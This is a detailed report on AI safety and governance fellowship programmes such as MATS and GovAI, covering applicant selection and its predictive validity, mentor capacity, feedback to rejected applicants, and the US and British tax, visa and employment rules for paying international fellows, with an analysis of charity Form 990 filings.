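Of the 445 people who chose the policy and strategy track, 17 (3.8%) received offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of those 17 may have been offered places with mentors in another track.

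It is too early to know how the fellows chosen in this way performed. For the three cohorts before theirs, MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores on a standard coding test with admission decisions and mentors' later ratings. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. Among those admitted, however, the scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

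The rest of the application predicted mentors' ratings only somewhat better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines coding scores with education, technical background and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for things like publications and independence. Together, these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The writer summarizes this as less than 25%, although two of the three results are higher. All three figures probably overstate what an application can predict, because the cohorts had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data. Among 67 people, seven predictors unrelated to the ratings would explain about 11% of the variation by chance.

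Part of the explanation is restriction of range, which weakens correlations among people a programme has already selected. A reader of *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, a student group's account of a similar result, gave the example of professional basketball. Height has little to do with pay among players in the top American league because nearly all short people have already been excluded, but teams are still right to choose tall players.

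The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a programme admits people on one test score alone. Let *r* be the correlation between the score and later performance among all applicants, and let *u* be the spread (standard deviation) of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. The correlation among those admitted is then

*r′* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

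If scores follow a bell curve and the programme takes the top 5.7%, *u* is about 0.37. A fairly strong correlation of 0.5 among applicants would then fall to about 0.21 among fellows.

MATS did not admit people on coding scores alone, so the spread of scores shrank less than this. But choosing on several qualities also weakens the correlation, because someone who got in with a poor coding score probably had an unusual strength elsewhere, such as good publications, and may do just as well as a strong programmer.

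The 2026 data also show restriction of range. Across all applicants to the empirical track, an applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher application score than one they didn't rank 82% of the time. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the figure is 68%, according to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*. The 82% is partly circular, because most people with low scores never reached a mentor who could rank them.

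Restriction of range is still unlikely to be hiding a strong relationship between coding scores and ratings. The three cohorts combined give a correlation of about −0.09 among 198 fellows, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14. Even the shrunken correlation of 0.21 would be well outside that range. So MATS learns very little from the coding test about which of its fellows mentors will rate highly. These results don't show how the people it rejected for low coding scores would have performed, because no mentor ever rated them.

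The ratings may be part of the problem. Mentors score fellows separately on skill, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but fellows who score high on one usually score high on the others, so mentors may be recording one general impression four times. If that impression depends on whether the project happened to work, no application could predict it well.

A test from outside the programme gives a similar result. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one MATS stream, for which 87 applicants completed a five-hour engineering task. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between their application scores and their results on the task. The margin of error runs from −0.17 to 0.26, and these applicants had already passed several cuts, so the result is also consistent with a modest relationship in the full pool.

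The problem also occurs outside AI safety. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied students on joint medical and doctoral programmes in the United States and found that nothing in their applications predicted how well they did. The Yale organisers found no correlation between interview scores and students' later involvement in the group, even in terms when they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. They then began admitting everyone they interviewed. That was practical for a student-run discussion course, but it is not for a programme that pays each fellow thousands of pounds.

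For a programme with limited places, an application can probably help to exclude clearly unsuitable people, but not to rank good candidates. The 126th and 127th choices are likely to be almost interchangeable. This conclusion doesn't apply directly to GovAI, which does not select for coding. Its work test is closer to what fellows will do, so it may predict performance better, but the only way to find out would be to compare the test results with supervisors' later opinions.

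AI tools have made written applications harder to trust. MATS forbids applicants to use a language model to write any part of an application unless a form allows it, though MATS itself used one to mark applications in summer 2026. It also set a test of research taste, the ability to recognise a promising research question. Applicants flagged for misusing AI tended to do well on that test, but mentors rarely chose them.

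### Three months of supervised work

GovAI fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and have only ten left for the project, so they need to choose their question carefully. It has to be one that nobody has answered properly, that some official or researcher wants answered, and that one person can finish working on by April. GovAI's research managers and the supervisor help the fellow choose. The research managers also advise on the form of the result, since an op-ed can appear while the fellow is still in London, but a journal article will usually still be in peer review long after the fellowship ends.

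Fellows meet their supervisor and attend a weekly seminar and workshops on relevant skills. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) features 36 fellows, as many as GovAI seems to have had in all of 2024. Some extended earlier work, while others took up a subject that was new to them. GovAI published the wrap-up on 9 October, six months after the fellowship finished.

MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more frequent contact online. They write a research plan about halfway through and present a poster at a symposium at the end. One alumnus, Naci, works on ways to verify how people develop and use AI, which MATS says could help countries reach international agreements. This governance question needs technical knowledge, so it suits a programme with mentors in both governance and technical research.

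Research managers do much of the supervision that people might expect from a mentor. At MATS, they meet most fellows weekly, comment on plans and help when a project gets stuck. MATS tells applicants that research managers may also coach them on productivity, give career advice or help with a conference submission. This lets the mentor spend the weekly hour on the research itself. Research managers don't need to be experts on every fellow's subject, so they are much easier to hire than additional leading researchers.

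Many fellows stay longer than three months. Pivotal's programme lasts nine weeks, but it offers up to six more months of funding, mentoring and office space, and it accepted about 90% of the fellows in its last cohort who applied for an extension. MATS accepts about 80% of extension applicants. After summer 2025, 75 of its 98 researchers stayed on for six months. For most of them, MATS was a nine-month programme, so any estimate of the cost per fellow that covers only the first 12 weeks leaves out much of the spending.

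### Why mentors limit the number of places

Mentors at MATS volunteer their time and choose their own fellows. The programme cannot require them to take more fellows than they want or to accept a particular applicant. In winter 2024–25, MATS planned for 80 fellows but ended up with 77, because some mentors took fewer than it had offered them and it could not find enough replacements.

In its account of how it selects mentors, MATS reports that 87 people applied that winter, and together they wanted 223 fellows. Twelve advisers from research groups, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants out of 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to cover more kinds of research. Of the 38 mentors it ended up with, only six worked on governance, and they had eight fellows between them, about a tenth of the cohort.

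MATS is short of mentors whom its advisers rate highly. It could have filled many more places by accepting everyone who volunteered to mentor, but quality would have fallen somewhat. The advisers judge which mentors are good enough, and they come from the same small field as the mentors. MATS calls the arrangement a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. This is reasonable because staff cannot judge every branch of research themselves. It could also keep out unconventional work if the advisers share blind spots, and MATS partly guards against this by accepting some mentors with lower scores.

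The shortage is more serious in the jobs fellows hope to get afterwards. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly on the technical side. Many said they had money to hire but too few senior people to supervise new staff, so they looked for people who could work almost independently from the start and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. A fellowship helps because it lets a senior researcher observe someone for three months. In the smaller number of governance interviews, the main gap was experience of how government works.

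The interviews produced six proposals:

- Employers could assess candidates over a longer period, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who needs close supervision.
- Programmes could run four-week work trials, which would let employers see four or five times as many people but produce less research.
- Mentors could complete a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence.
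- Technical fellows could practise on large shared codebases.
- Governance fellows could work inside congressional offices, agencies or think tanks instead of writing policy projects on their own.
- All fellows could learn more about the wider field, including forecasting and the economics of computing power.

None of these would directly create more senior researchers. Most would help employers pick people who need less supervision, which is useful to the employers but doesn't help anyone else. Longer assessments would also take more of the senior researchers' time. The placements in government look more promising, because civil servants and congressional staff would do some of the supervising, so the field would depend less on its own few experts.

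The standard evaluation takes little effort and is worth trying, but the selection data suggest that it may not help much. If mentors already give a fellow similar marks for every quality, a longer form may just record the same opinion more times. Employers would also need to know which mentors are generous, since an 8 from one may be worth a 6 from another.

### Applicants who are turned down

In summer 2026 MATS turned down or waitlisted more than 2,000 people. They included 63 waitlisted applicants whom mentors had ranked, and several hundred others who had reached a work test or interview.

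Rejected applicants receive varying amounts of advice. In 2026, one of them collected rejection letters from 20 organisations, including GovAI, MATS, Pivotal and Constellation, and later added several more. Almost every organisation encouraged people to apply again, and nearly half of the letters recommended BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. A few letters were only a few sentences long and gave no advice. The letters had been sent to the collector and some friends, so they are not a representative sample. The standard advice understandably frustrates people, since someone who has reached a final interview has probably already taken the introductory course.

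The best rejection letters took account of why the person had failed. ML4Good, which runs short training courses, has seven versions, including one for people who applied for the wrong kind of programme and one for people who are too experienced, whom it invites to apply as teachers. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and one applicant who had reached the last stage received long comments on their work test, largely written by an AI model. Horizon's career accelerator offers the most, inviting its strongest rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington, giving them $400 towards help with future applications, and adding them to lists that employers can consult.

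Individual feedback takes time, and in some countries it carries a legal risk if it suggests that the organisation discriminated against someone. Few programmes could write 2,000 personal letters, but they could reasonably write to the last hundred or so applicants they reject, who have put in the most work and are the most likely to succeed elsewhere. Telling these applicants that they nearly got in takes almost no effort and may be the most useful feedback, because they otherwise cannot know how close they came.

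Reapplying makes sense for some people. MATS says it regularly accepts candidates who have applied many times, and in its 2026 data returning applicants did better than new ones, mainly because they passed the early stages more often. They may have improved, or weaker candidates may not have reapplied.

Programmes could also refer promising applicants directly to each other and share a database, as the letter collector proposed. Someone is already building such a database. Data protection law could complicate sharing, and organisations may not trust each other's judgement. A shared record could also do harm if it led other programmes to repeat one programme's mistaken rejection. Judging by the evidence from MATS, such mistakes are probably common among good candidates, who at least get several independent chances when they apply to programmes separately.

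## Paying researchers in many countries

A programme that wants researchers from many countries has to decide where they will work and in what legal form it will pay them. A Kenyan applicant who wins a place at GovAI in London can get a visa through the programme, but could not take a place in Washington, where GovAI accepts only people who already have the right to work in the United States. The location also affects how to pay them, because a US charity can send a stipend to Nairobi without deducting American tax but may have to withhold up to 30% if the same person comes to California.

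### Three ways to reach people abroad

The most familiar model brings everyone to one city, so the programme has to allow time for immigration procedures. For summer 2026, GovAI planned to make final decisions in March and start on 8 June, which left ten to fourteen weeks for visas and travel. A month's delay uses up a third of a three-month fellowship. The model also excludes people who cannot leave a child or a job for that long.

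A remote fellowship avoids these problems. The organisation needs no office in the fellow's country, and if it pays a grant or a contractor's fee, it usually does not become an employer there. Hiring ten fellows in ten countries as employees would burden a small charity with ten payrolls and ten sets of rules on dismissal, holiday and social insurance, all for people who leave after a few months. Specialist firms will employ someone abroad on a client's behalf, but their fees are hard to justify for so short a placement.

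Remote fellows usually have to arrange their own workspace and internet connection. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) puts internet penetration in Africa at 37%, compared with 67% worldwide. Anyone who can complete an online work test presumably has some internet access, but weekly video calls with a mentor require a better connection.

The third model is to fund a programme that people in the country run. ILINA in Nairobi, for example, trains African researchers to work on AI governance and safety. A local programme can pay people in their own currency, bring them together without visas, and hire them under employment rules that its staff already know. It can also study questions that a London programme would probably overlook. A 2023 Kenyan bill would introduce licensing for robotics and AI, and Okolo and Raji report criticism that it is too narrow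 and lacks effective enforcement. A researcher in Nairobi who can meet the people behind the bill is better placed to study it than one in London. There is similar work to do elsewhere, since 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025.

Local priorities may differ from the donor's. The African Union's AI strategy treats environmental harm, including electronic waste and the threat that data centres pose to water supplies, as one of four main risks. A funder that cares mainly about human extinction might consider a project on water use outside its field. A fellowship programme would then have to choose between a question that matters locally and one that will help it win the next grant.

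A local programme also needs its own managers and experienced mentors, who are scarce even in London. And a US foundation has more paperwork when it funds a foreign organisation. Unless the foundation can show that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity, it has to monitor how the recipient spends the money and report on it to the IRS.

Some programmes combine international recruitment with placements at established research organisations. Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship, a technical programme, is one example. It can find talented people in countries with few AI safety researchers, but it still depends on hosts elsewhere to supervise them.

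### Grant, fee or wage

A programme can pay its fellows in three legal forms. A grant supports the fellow's own study or research. A contractor's fee pays a self-employed person for an agreed piece of work. Wages pay an employee for time that the employer directs. Tax authorities and courts classify the payment by what the fellow has to do for it, even if the programme calls it a stipend.

In its older guidance for foundations, the IRS, the US tax authority, gives an example of a grant in which a foundation pays someone to write a book and the writer performs no services for the foundation. Under the same guidance, a consultant's fee for helping the foundation plan or evaluate its projects is not a grant. By the simpler test in University of Richmond's *Scholarships and Fellowships*, a fellowship payment is a wage if the recipient has to perform services to get it.

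A GovAI fellow who chooses a question and publishes the answer under their own name is in a fairly similar position to the person writing the book. Anthropic's fellows work on projects that its mentors propose, so their research looks more like work for the company. MATS fellows placed with Coefficient Giving help to investigate grants, which closely resembles the consultant's job in the IRS guidance. GovAI's Applied Track could involve either a fellow's own project, such as an event they design and run, or work for GovAI, such as running its annual conference.

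Each programme may already treat such fellows as employees, so these comparisons do not show that any of them has chosen the wrong form. GovAI counts its seasonal fellows among its staff costs, which suggests that it employs at least some of them.

Calling a wage a stipend can save money at first. An American employer and employee normally each pay 7.65% of wages in social security and Medicare taxes. A taxable fellowship is exempt from this withholding, according to George Washington University's *Tax Implications and Reporting Requirements of Payments to Nonresident Aliens*. On a $21,000 stipend, the organisation and the fellow would each save about $1,600. But if the IRS later decided that 30 such fellows had been employees, the organisation would owe about $48,000 for the employer's share alone, before penalties and interest. Foreign fellows on student or exchange visas are often exempt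 from these taxes even when they earn wages, so the savings apply mostly to American fellows.

Fellows can also lose out when they are paid by grant instead of employed. An employee may have a right to sick pay, paid holiday or insurance against injury at work, and the employer deducts tax from their pay. Someone on a grant generally gets none of this and has to set money aside for tax.

### When the United States taxes a stipend

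The IRS's *Topic no. 421, Scholarships, fellowship grants, and other grants* exempts a fellowship grant from tax only if the recipient is studying for a degree and spends the money on tuition, required fees, or books and equipment for courses. Money for rent, food and travel is taxable. A GovAI fellow in Washington who is not a student therefore owes tax on the whole stipend, while a Stanford undergraduate owes tax on any part of a summer stipend spent on rent. Programmes generally don't withhold tax from fellowship grants to US citizens and residents, who may have to send estimated payments to the IRS themselves.

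Different rules apply to people whom the law calls non-resident aliens, meaning foreigners who live abroad or are only visiting. They generally owe US tax only on income from American sources, according to the IRS. The source of a wage or a contractor's fee is the place where the person works. The source of a fellowship grant is normally the payer's country of residence, with an exception for activities outside the United States. SDSU Research Foundation's *U.S. Income Sourcing Rules* sets out the combinations:

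| Payer | Place of work | Fellowship grant | Pay for services |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | United States | US income | US income |
| American | Abroad | Foreign income | Foreign income |
| Foreign | United States | Foreign income | US income |
| Foreign | Abroad | Foreign income | Foreign income |

Whether a payment is a grant or pay for services changes the source of the income only when a foreign organisation funds work in the United States. For example, if a Swiss charity gives a Kenyan researcher a grant for a month of her own study in Berkeley, the income is foreign-source, but if it pays her to do research there on its behalf, the income is generally US-source.

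The exception for activities abroad comes from the IRS's *Special Rules for Determining Sources of Scholarships and Fellowship Grants* (1995). The 1993 draft covered only scholarships and fellowship grants. After public comments, the IRS added "targeted grants", which a charity or an American public body gives for work in the public interest. This helps programmes whose fellows do something other than study or research. If a US charity paid someone to organise a conference on AI policy in Nairobi, the payment might not qualify as a fellowship grant, but it could still count as foreign income as a targeted grant. A company's grant for the same conference could not qualify as a targeted grant.

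Paying a stipend through an agent does not change its source. If a Kenyan foundation used an American charity only to transfer a stipend, the foundation would still be the payer. A fiscal sponsor, however, usually takes legal responsibility for the project, so the IRS would probably treat the sponsor as the payer.

Americans do not benefit from the exception. A US citizen who spends three months at GovAI's London office has to report the stipend to the IRS, even though all the work took place in Britain.

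### The same stipend in Nairobi and in California

Suppose a US charity awards $8,000 to a researcher in Nairobi to spend ten weeks on her own project. She is Kenyan, has no right to live in the United States, and works from home. Her income is foreign whether the charity pays it as a grant or as a contractor's fee, so she owes no US tax and the charity withholds nothing. UCLA's *Scholarships & Fellowships* adds that foreign-source grants do not have to be reported to the IRS as income of this kind. The charity would still normally ask her to sign a form confirming that she is not American, and it would keep a record of where she worked. She receives $8,000, minus bank charges and exchange-rate losses, and may owe tax in Kenya.

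The calculation is harder if the charity flies the Kenyan researcher to Washington for a week. The IRS generally splits wages between countries according to the days worked in each. In its example, a Dutch resident earned $80,000 for 240 days' work, 60 of them in the United States, so $20,000 was US-source income. A contractor can usually apply the same method, so one week out of ten would make $800 of her fee US-source income. The 1995 rule has no such formula for a grant, although dividing it by days would be a natural approach.

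If she spends all ten weeks in Berkeley, the whole grant is American income. All of it is also taxable, because non-residents who are not studying for a degree get no exemption for any part of a grant, according to the University of Minnesota's *Scholarship and Fellowship Payments*. The charity has to deduct the tax before it pays her.

The usual withholding rate is 30%, according to the IRS's *Withholding federal income tax on scholarships, fellowships and grants*. It falls to 14% for visitors with certain visas, including the J visa for exchange visitors, if the money is connected to a tax-free scholarship or comes from an eligible organisation. Tax-exempt charities are eligible, and Justia's copy of the law also lists governments and international organisations. AI companies are not on the list, so they would generally have to withhold more than twice as much as a charity from the same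 grant to a visiting researcher.

| Where she works and who pays | Tax withheld | Amount she receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi, US charity | $0 | $8,000 |
| California on a J visa, US charity | $1,120 | $6,880 |
| California on a J visa, US company | $2,400 | $5,600 |

Withholding is an advance payment of tax, and the final bill may be lower. If the grant was her only American income that year, the researcher on a J visa would probably owe 10% of it, or $800. She could claim back $320 of the $1,120 the charity withheld by filing a tax return the following year, but until then she would have to live in Berkeley on $6,880.

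For her to receive the full $8,000 after withholding, a programme must award $8,000 / (1 − *t*), where *t* is the withholding rate. That comes to $9,302 at 14% and $11,429 at 30%. Free housing can reduce her cash further, because the tax applies to payments in kind as well as in cash, according to Day Pitney's *Scholarships Grants and Foreign Students Tax Compliance Tips for U.S. Institutions*. If the charity also gave her a room worth $4,000, it would probably have to withhold 14% of $12,000, or $1,680, all from her cash stipend.

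These rates can depend on where she lived before the visit, but not on her nationality. Minnesota State's *Nonresident Alien Taxation* notes that some tax treaties exempt scholarships and fellowships. The United States has no income tax treaty with Kenya, so she might have $1,120 withheld at first, while a colleague covered by a treaty exemption received the same grant in full. The charity must report the grant and the withholding on Forms 1042 and 1042-S. If it employed her instead, it would withhold tax at the IRS's graduated rates for wages.

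### Why private foundations need advance approval

A private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company, must also have the IRS approve its procedure before it pays fellows directly. Otherwise, it owes an excise tax on grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes. Congress introduced the rule in 1969, after the Ford Foundation gave travel and study grants to aides of the late Senator Robert Kennedy. The concern was that a wealthy donor could use a foundation to reward friends and allies.

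According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, the foundation must show that it chooses recipients from a reasonably broad group, using criteria related to the purpose of the grant, and that the people who choose don't stand to gain from the result. It must also collect reports on whether recipients did the work. The grant must fall into a permitted category. One is scholarships at a university or similar institution. Another, which fits research fellowships rather well, is grants to achieve a specific objective, produce a report or improve a skill.

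The foundation does not need fresh approval for every cohort, because the IRS says one approval covers later programmes unless their procedures differ materially from those in the original request. A foundation executive quoted in Candid's *The Fine Print* complained that it was hard to know what "differ materially" means. The foundation also has to keep records. According to the IRS's *Advance approval of private foundation grants*, these should include the information it used to assess candidates and any relationship between a recipient and the foundation.

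A 1981 IRS ruling concerned a foundation that had asked for approval of its procedure, heard nothing for 45 days and treated the procedure as approved, only for the IRS to reject it later. The foundation could pay the remaining instalments of grants it had already awarded without owing the tax, but it could not renew those grants without owing it. Likewise, a foundation that had paid half of an $8,000 stipend before the rejection could pay the other half, but would owe the tax if it extended the fellowship.

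A foundation can avoid the rule by giving money to a host organisation that chooses the fellows, provided the host chooses completely independently and the foundation does not earmark the money for anyone by name. This is one practical advantage of funding a whole cohort through a host such as GovAI or ERA. Independence can be harder to establish when the funder's staff also mentor fellows and help to choose them. The arrangement may still be lawful, for example if the foundation has an approved procedure of its own, but the foundation would need to check.

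Public charities do not need advance approval, because the rule applies only to private foundations. Charities draw support from more sources, which makes it harder for one donor to use their money as if it were the donor's own. They must still spend the money for charitable purposes. In *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956), the IRS told charities that pay individuals to record each recipient's name and address, the amount and the purpose. A small US charity can therefore begin paying fellows as soon as it has money and a sensible way to keep records.

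### Employment status and visas in Britain

British law has a category between employees and the self-employed called "workers", who agree to do work personally for an organisation that is not simply a customer of their own business. Workers have a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday, whatever their contract calls them. A fellow who must produce research for the host, full-time and under supervision, may well be a worker. A fellow who is free to study what they like and owes the host nothing in return has a weaker claim to that status.

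The minimum wage is unlikely to be a problem for the better-funded London programmes. GovAI's stipend comes to almost £27 an hour over a 37.5-hour week, compared with a 2026 adult minimum wage of a little under £13. Programmes that pay a small allowance are at greater risk. Charities can take on unpaid volunteers, but the exemption from the minimum wage generally lets them cover only expenses and basic subsistence. A cash stipend of £100 a week could therefore cause more legal trouble than no stipend.

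Britain's Government Authorised Exchange visa is a temporary visa for placements of this kind. It covers research, training and work experience under approved schemes, requires a sponsor, and does not lead to permanent residence. GovAI says only that it sponsors a three-month temporary work visa, which would fit this route.

The table shows how some of the main programmes treat applicants from abroad. The details for MATS and ERA come from Larkin's directory.

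| Programme | Position on visas |
|---|---|
| GovAI, London | Can sponsor a three-month work visa |
| GovAI, Washington | Requires an existing right to work in the US |
| MATS | Sponsors a J-1 exchange visa if needed |
| ERA, Cambridge | Covers visa costs |
| Anthropic | Does not sponsor visas |

A programme that refunds visa fees may not sponsor visas, so an applicant who needs a sponsor should ask about both. A refund does not help someone who cannot apply without a sponsor.

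GovAI's stricter rule in Washington makes some sense because the programme prepares people for careers in American AI policy, and many of the government jobs that follow require US citizenship. A foreign researcher might also find it hard to use the contacts made there. But the rule excludes people who would learn how American policy works and take that knowledge home, which matters because several of the largest AI companies are based in the United States. Some applicants may also have to go through background checks or sanctions screening.

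### Equal stipends or local ones

MATS appears to pay the same stipend in Berkeley and London, since Larkin lists $1,250 a week for the programme, which runs in both cities. It covers housing separately, by providing it in Berkeley and paying an allowance in London. GovAI and Anthropic vary their stipends by location, and both pay less in London than in the United States.

These cities are all expensive, so the differences are small compared with the adjustment a programme might make for Nairobi. The argument for local rates is that stipends exist to cover living costs, which vary by place. Suppose $4,000 buys the same standard of living in Nairobi as $8,000 does in London, and that a remote fellowship at the London rate costs $16,000 in total, including the $8,000 stipend. Paying the Nairobi rate would save $4,000 per fellow, so a budget of $480,000 would pay for 40 fellows instead of 30.

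Halving the stipend reduces the total cost by only a quarter, because selection, supervision and administration cost about $8,000 a place wherever the fellow lives. If the lower stipend drove away the strongest candidates, the programme would be spending that $8,000 on people it wanted less.

Supporters of equal stipends point out that the fellows do the same work. Two members of a remote cohort may share a mentor and write a paper together, and if one were paid half as much as the other, she would have good reason to resent it. A researcher good enough to win a place may also be able to find remote work for a foreign company at an international rate. She also pays international prices for some things, such as a laptop or a flight to a conference.

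High stipends can harm local institutions. Okolo and Raji observe that organisations in poorer countries already struggle to keep talented people when technology companies abroad offer higher salaries and better resources. A fellowship paying $800 a week could draw a lecturer away from a university that cannot match that pay, and then end after ten weeks. Funding a post at the university, or letting the lecturer take the fellowship part-time, would do less damage.

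Paying everyone in a remote cohort the same stipend, with separate help for unusually high costs, seems the best compromise. MATS already does something like this for rent. A fellow in Nairobi could then save more than one in London, but a programme that values their research equally should be able to accept that.

### Where fellows live and work

Entry rules affect which countries a programme's applicants come from. Everyone in GovAI's Washington cohort must already be a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work, so few are likely to have applied from Africa or South-East Asia. The London programme can draw more widely, but a fellow on a three-month visa who wants to stay must find an employer willing to sponsor another visa.

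The alumni destinations GovAI advertises are heavily Western. They include governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union, think tanks such as RAND, and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. GovAI chose these examples to attract applicants, so they might leave out someone who joined a ministry in Nairobi, but they do suggest which careers GovAI expects applicants to find impressive.

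Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. The figure covers elite technical researchers from rich and poor countries alike, so the share among governance fellows could be much higher or lower. They also list Lagos, Johannesburg, São Paulo, Bangalore and Jakarta as growing centres for AI, which would give some fellows a reason to stay in or return to their own region.

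Whether a researcher's move abroad counts as a loss depends on the programme's purpose. A Kenyan lawyer who joins the British government's AI Security Institute may have more influence over the largest AI companies than she would at home. But if she is one of the few people in Kenya who could have improved its AI bill, her departure hurts the country. A programme meant to build expertise in Africa would have to count her move as a failure, even though one meant to reduce global risk might welcome it.

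Counting nationalities would not distinguish a Kenyan who has lived in Oxford for six years from one who applied from Nairobi, although the programme would change the second person's circumstances far more. Programmes would do better to record where each fellow lived when they applied, where they worked during the fellowship, and where they were two years later.

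## What public accounts and reports show

With some work, public records can show roughly what an organisation pays its fellows and which part of the world they live in. For a US charity, the place to start is Form 990, a public annual return that most larger charities file with the IRS. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, runs a free search site for these returns. Charities sometimes file under an unfamiliar name. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which runs paid fellowships in AI law and policy, files as Legal Priorities Inc, so its figures are in ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*.

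Small charities publish less. A charity with revenue below $200,000 and assets below $500,000 can file the shorter Form 990-EZ, which reports all grants on a single line and omits the schedules that count recipients. A charity with revenue below $50,000 can file a brief electronic notice with no spending figures. LawAI was small enough for the shorter return in 2020, when its revenue was $156,499. A new programme may therefore publish the least in its early years, when outsiders know little about it. A project with a fiscal sponsor files no return of its own, and the sponsor's totals include its spending without showing it separately.

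### Form 990 from front to back

In Part III of Form 990, a charity describes its three largest programmes and gives the total cost of each and the amount paid out as grants. The descriptions can be very general. For example, Partnership on AI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2026) lists activities including research, communication, public engagement and policy recommendations. A fellowship outside the three largest programmes may share a line with all the charity's other smaller programmes.

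*Statement of Functional Expenses* (2026), a copy of the 2025 page, shows that Part IX divides expenses by type and that its first three lines are for grants. Line 1 is for organisations and governments in the United States, line 2 for individuals in the United States, and line 3 for all recipients abroad. Line 3 is the hardest to interpret because an $8,000 stipend for a researcher in Nairobi and a $50,000 grant to a Kenyan institute would be part of the same total.

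A charity with more than $5,000 on line 2 must also complete Part III of Schedule I. It enters each type of grant, the number of recipients and the total amount, but does not name the individuals. Under the IRS's current *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024), stipends and fellowships count as grants, and charities must describe them in more specific terms than "educational". Charities do have to name each American organisation that received more than $5,000.

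Schedule F covers a charity's activities abroad. Part I applies once those activities bring in or cost more than $10,000, and it lists spending and the number of offices, and of employees, agents and contractors, in each region. Grants to individuals go in Part III if they total more than $5,000. The charity reports the type of grant, the region, the number of recipients and the amount. The IRS tells charities to leave out names to protect confidentiality, according to its *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. The regions are large. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are both in sub-Saharan Africa.

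The IRS classifies recipients by where they were living when the charity paid them, regardless of nationality. An American living in London goes on Schedule F, while a Kenyan living in California goes on Schedule I. Schedule F is therefore a poor guide to how international a cohort was, because a programme that brought fellows to Berkeley from 20 countries might report all of them as domestic.

### Twelve fellows at $8,000

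Suppose a US charity pays 12 fellows $8,000 each. Two live in the United States, seven in sub-Saharan Africa and three in Europe. The stipends come to $96,000, of which $16,000 stays in the United States and $80,000 goes abroad. These figures leave out the programme's other costs.

| Part of the return | If the stipends are grants | If the fellows are contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Part III, programme | $96,000 in expenses, all of it grants | $96,000 in expenses, none of it grants |
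| Part IX, line 2 | $16,000 | Nothing |
| Part IX, line 3 | $80,000 | Nothing |
| Part IX, line 11g (other fees) | Nothing | $96,000, mixed with other fees |
| Schedule I, Part III | 2 recipients, $16,000 | Nothing |
| Schedule F, Part I | $56,000 in Africa and $24,000 in Europe, as grantmaking | The same sums, as programme services |
| Schedule F, Part III | 7 recipients in Africa and 3 in Europe, $80,000 | Nothing |

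If the charity reports the stipends as grants, a reader can divide $56,000 by seven to find the amount of each. If it reports them as contractors' fees, the $96,000 goes on the same line as payments to a web designer or an event organiser. A charity has to itemise that line only when it exceeds 10% of total expenses. Schedule F would still show $80,000 of activity abroad, but would not show that the money was for fellowships. If the charity employed the fellows, their pay would go under salaries.

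A charity must follow IRS rules when choosing which column to use. The IRS excludes payments to contractors from Schedule I only if their main purpose is to meet the organisation's own direct and immediate needs, as with legal and accounting work. As with tax, what the fellow does matters more than what her contract calls her. But two charities could reasonably classify very similar fellowships differently, which would make their returns look quite different.

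### A real return

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which handled Stanford's stipends, also housed MATS in 2023. The figures below come from Civic Intelligence's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a third-party version of BERI's 2023 return.

| Part of the return | Entry | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Part III | MATS, total expenses | $3,722,621 |
| Part III | MATS, amount paid as grants | $541,552 |
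| Part IX, line 1 | Grants to US organisations | $68,183 |
| Part IX, line 2 | Grants to individuals in the US | $160,793 |
| Part IX, line 3 | Grants abroad | $618,336 |
| Part IX, line 11g | Other fees for services | $910,289 |
| Schedule F, Part I | Grants in Europe | $586,336 |
| Schedule F, Part I | Grants in South Asia | $32,000 |

MATS accounted for just over half of BERI's $6,952,488 in expenses, although BERI describes its main strategy as providing free services to university research groups. About 15% of the money spent on MATS, $541,552, went out as grants. That would pay for about 43 ten-week stipends at the programme's present rate of $1,250 a week. There may have been more fellows, because another charity could have paid some of them, or BERI could have paid them as contractors. The rest of the money went on expenses such as staff, offices and travel. Travel was BERI's largest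 single expense, at $1,573,815, and might include fellows' housing.

BERI's grants for MATS totalled $541,552, but its grants within the United States, to individuals and organisations together, came to only $228,976. At least $312,576 of the MATS grants must therefore have gone abroad, which is surprising for a programme based in Berkeley. The reason may be that MATS also had activities in London, as a grant to BERI from Founders Pledge that year mentions "MATS London".

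The grants in Europe and South Asia add up exactly to line 3, so the two parts of the return agree. On line 1, the return lists two recipients, the Centre for Effective Altruism ($40,380) and the University of California at Berkeley ($26,000). The remaining $1,803 went to organisations whose grants were too small to list.

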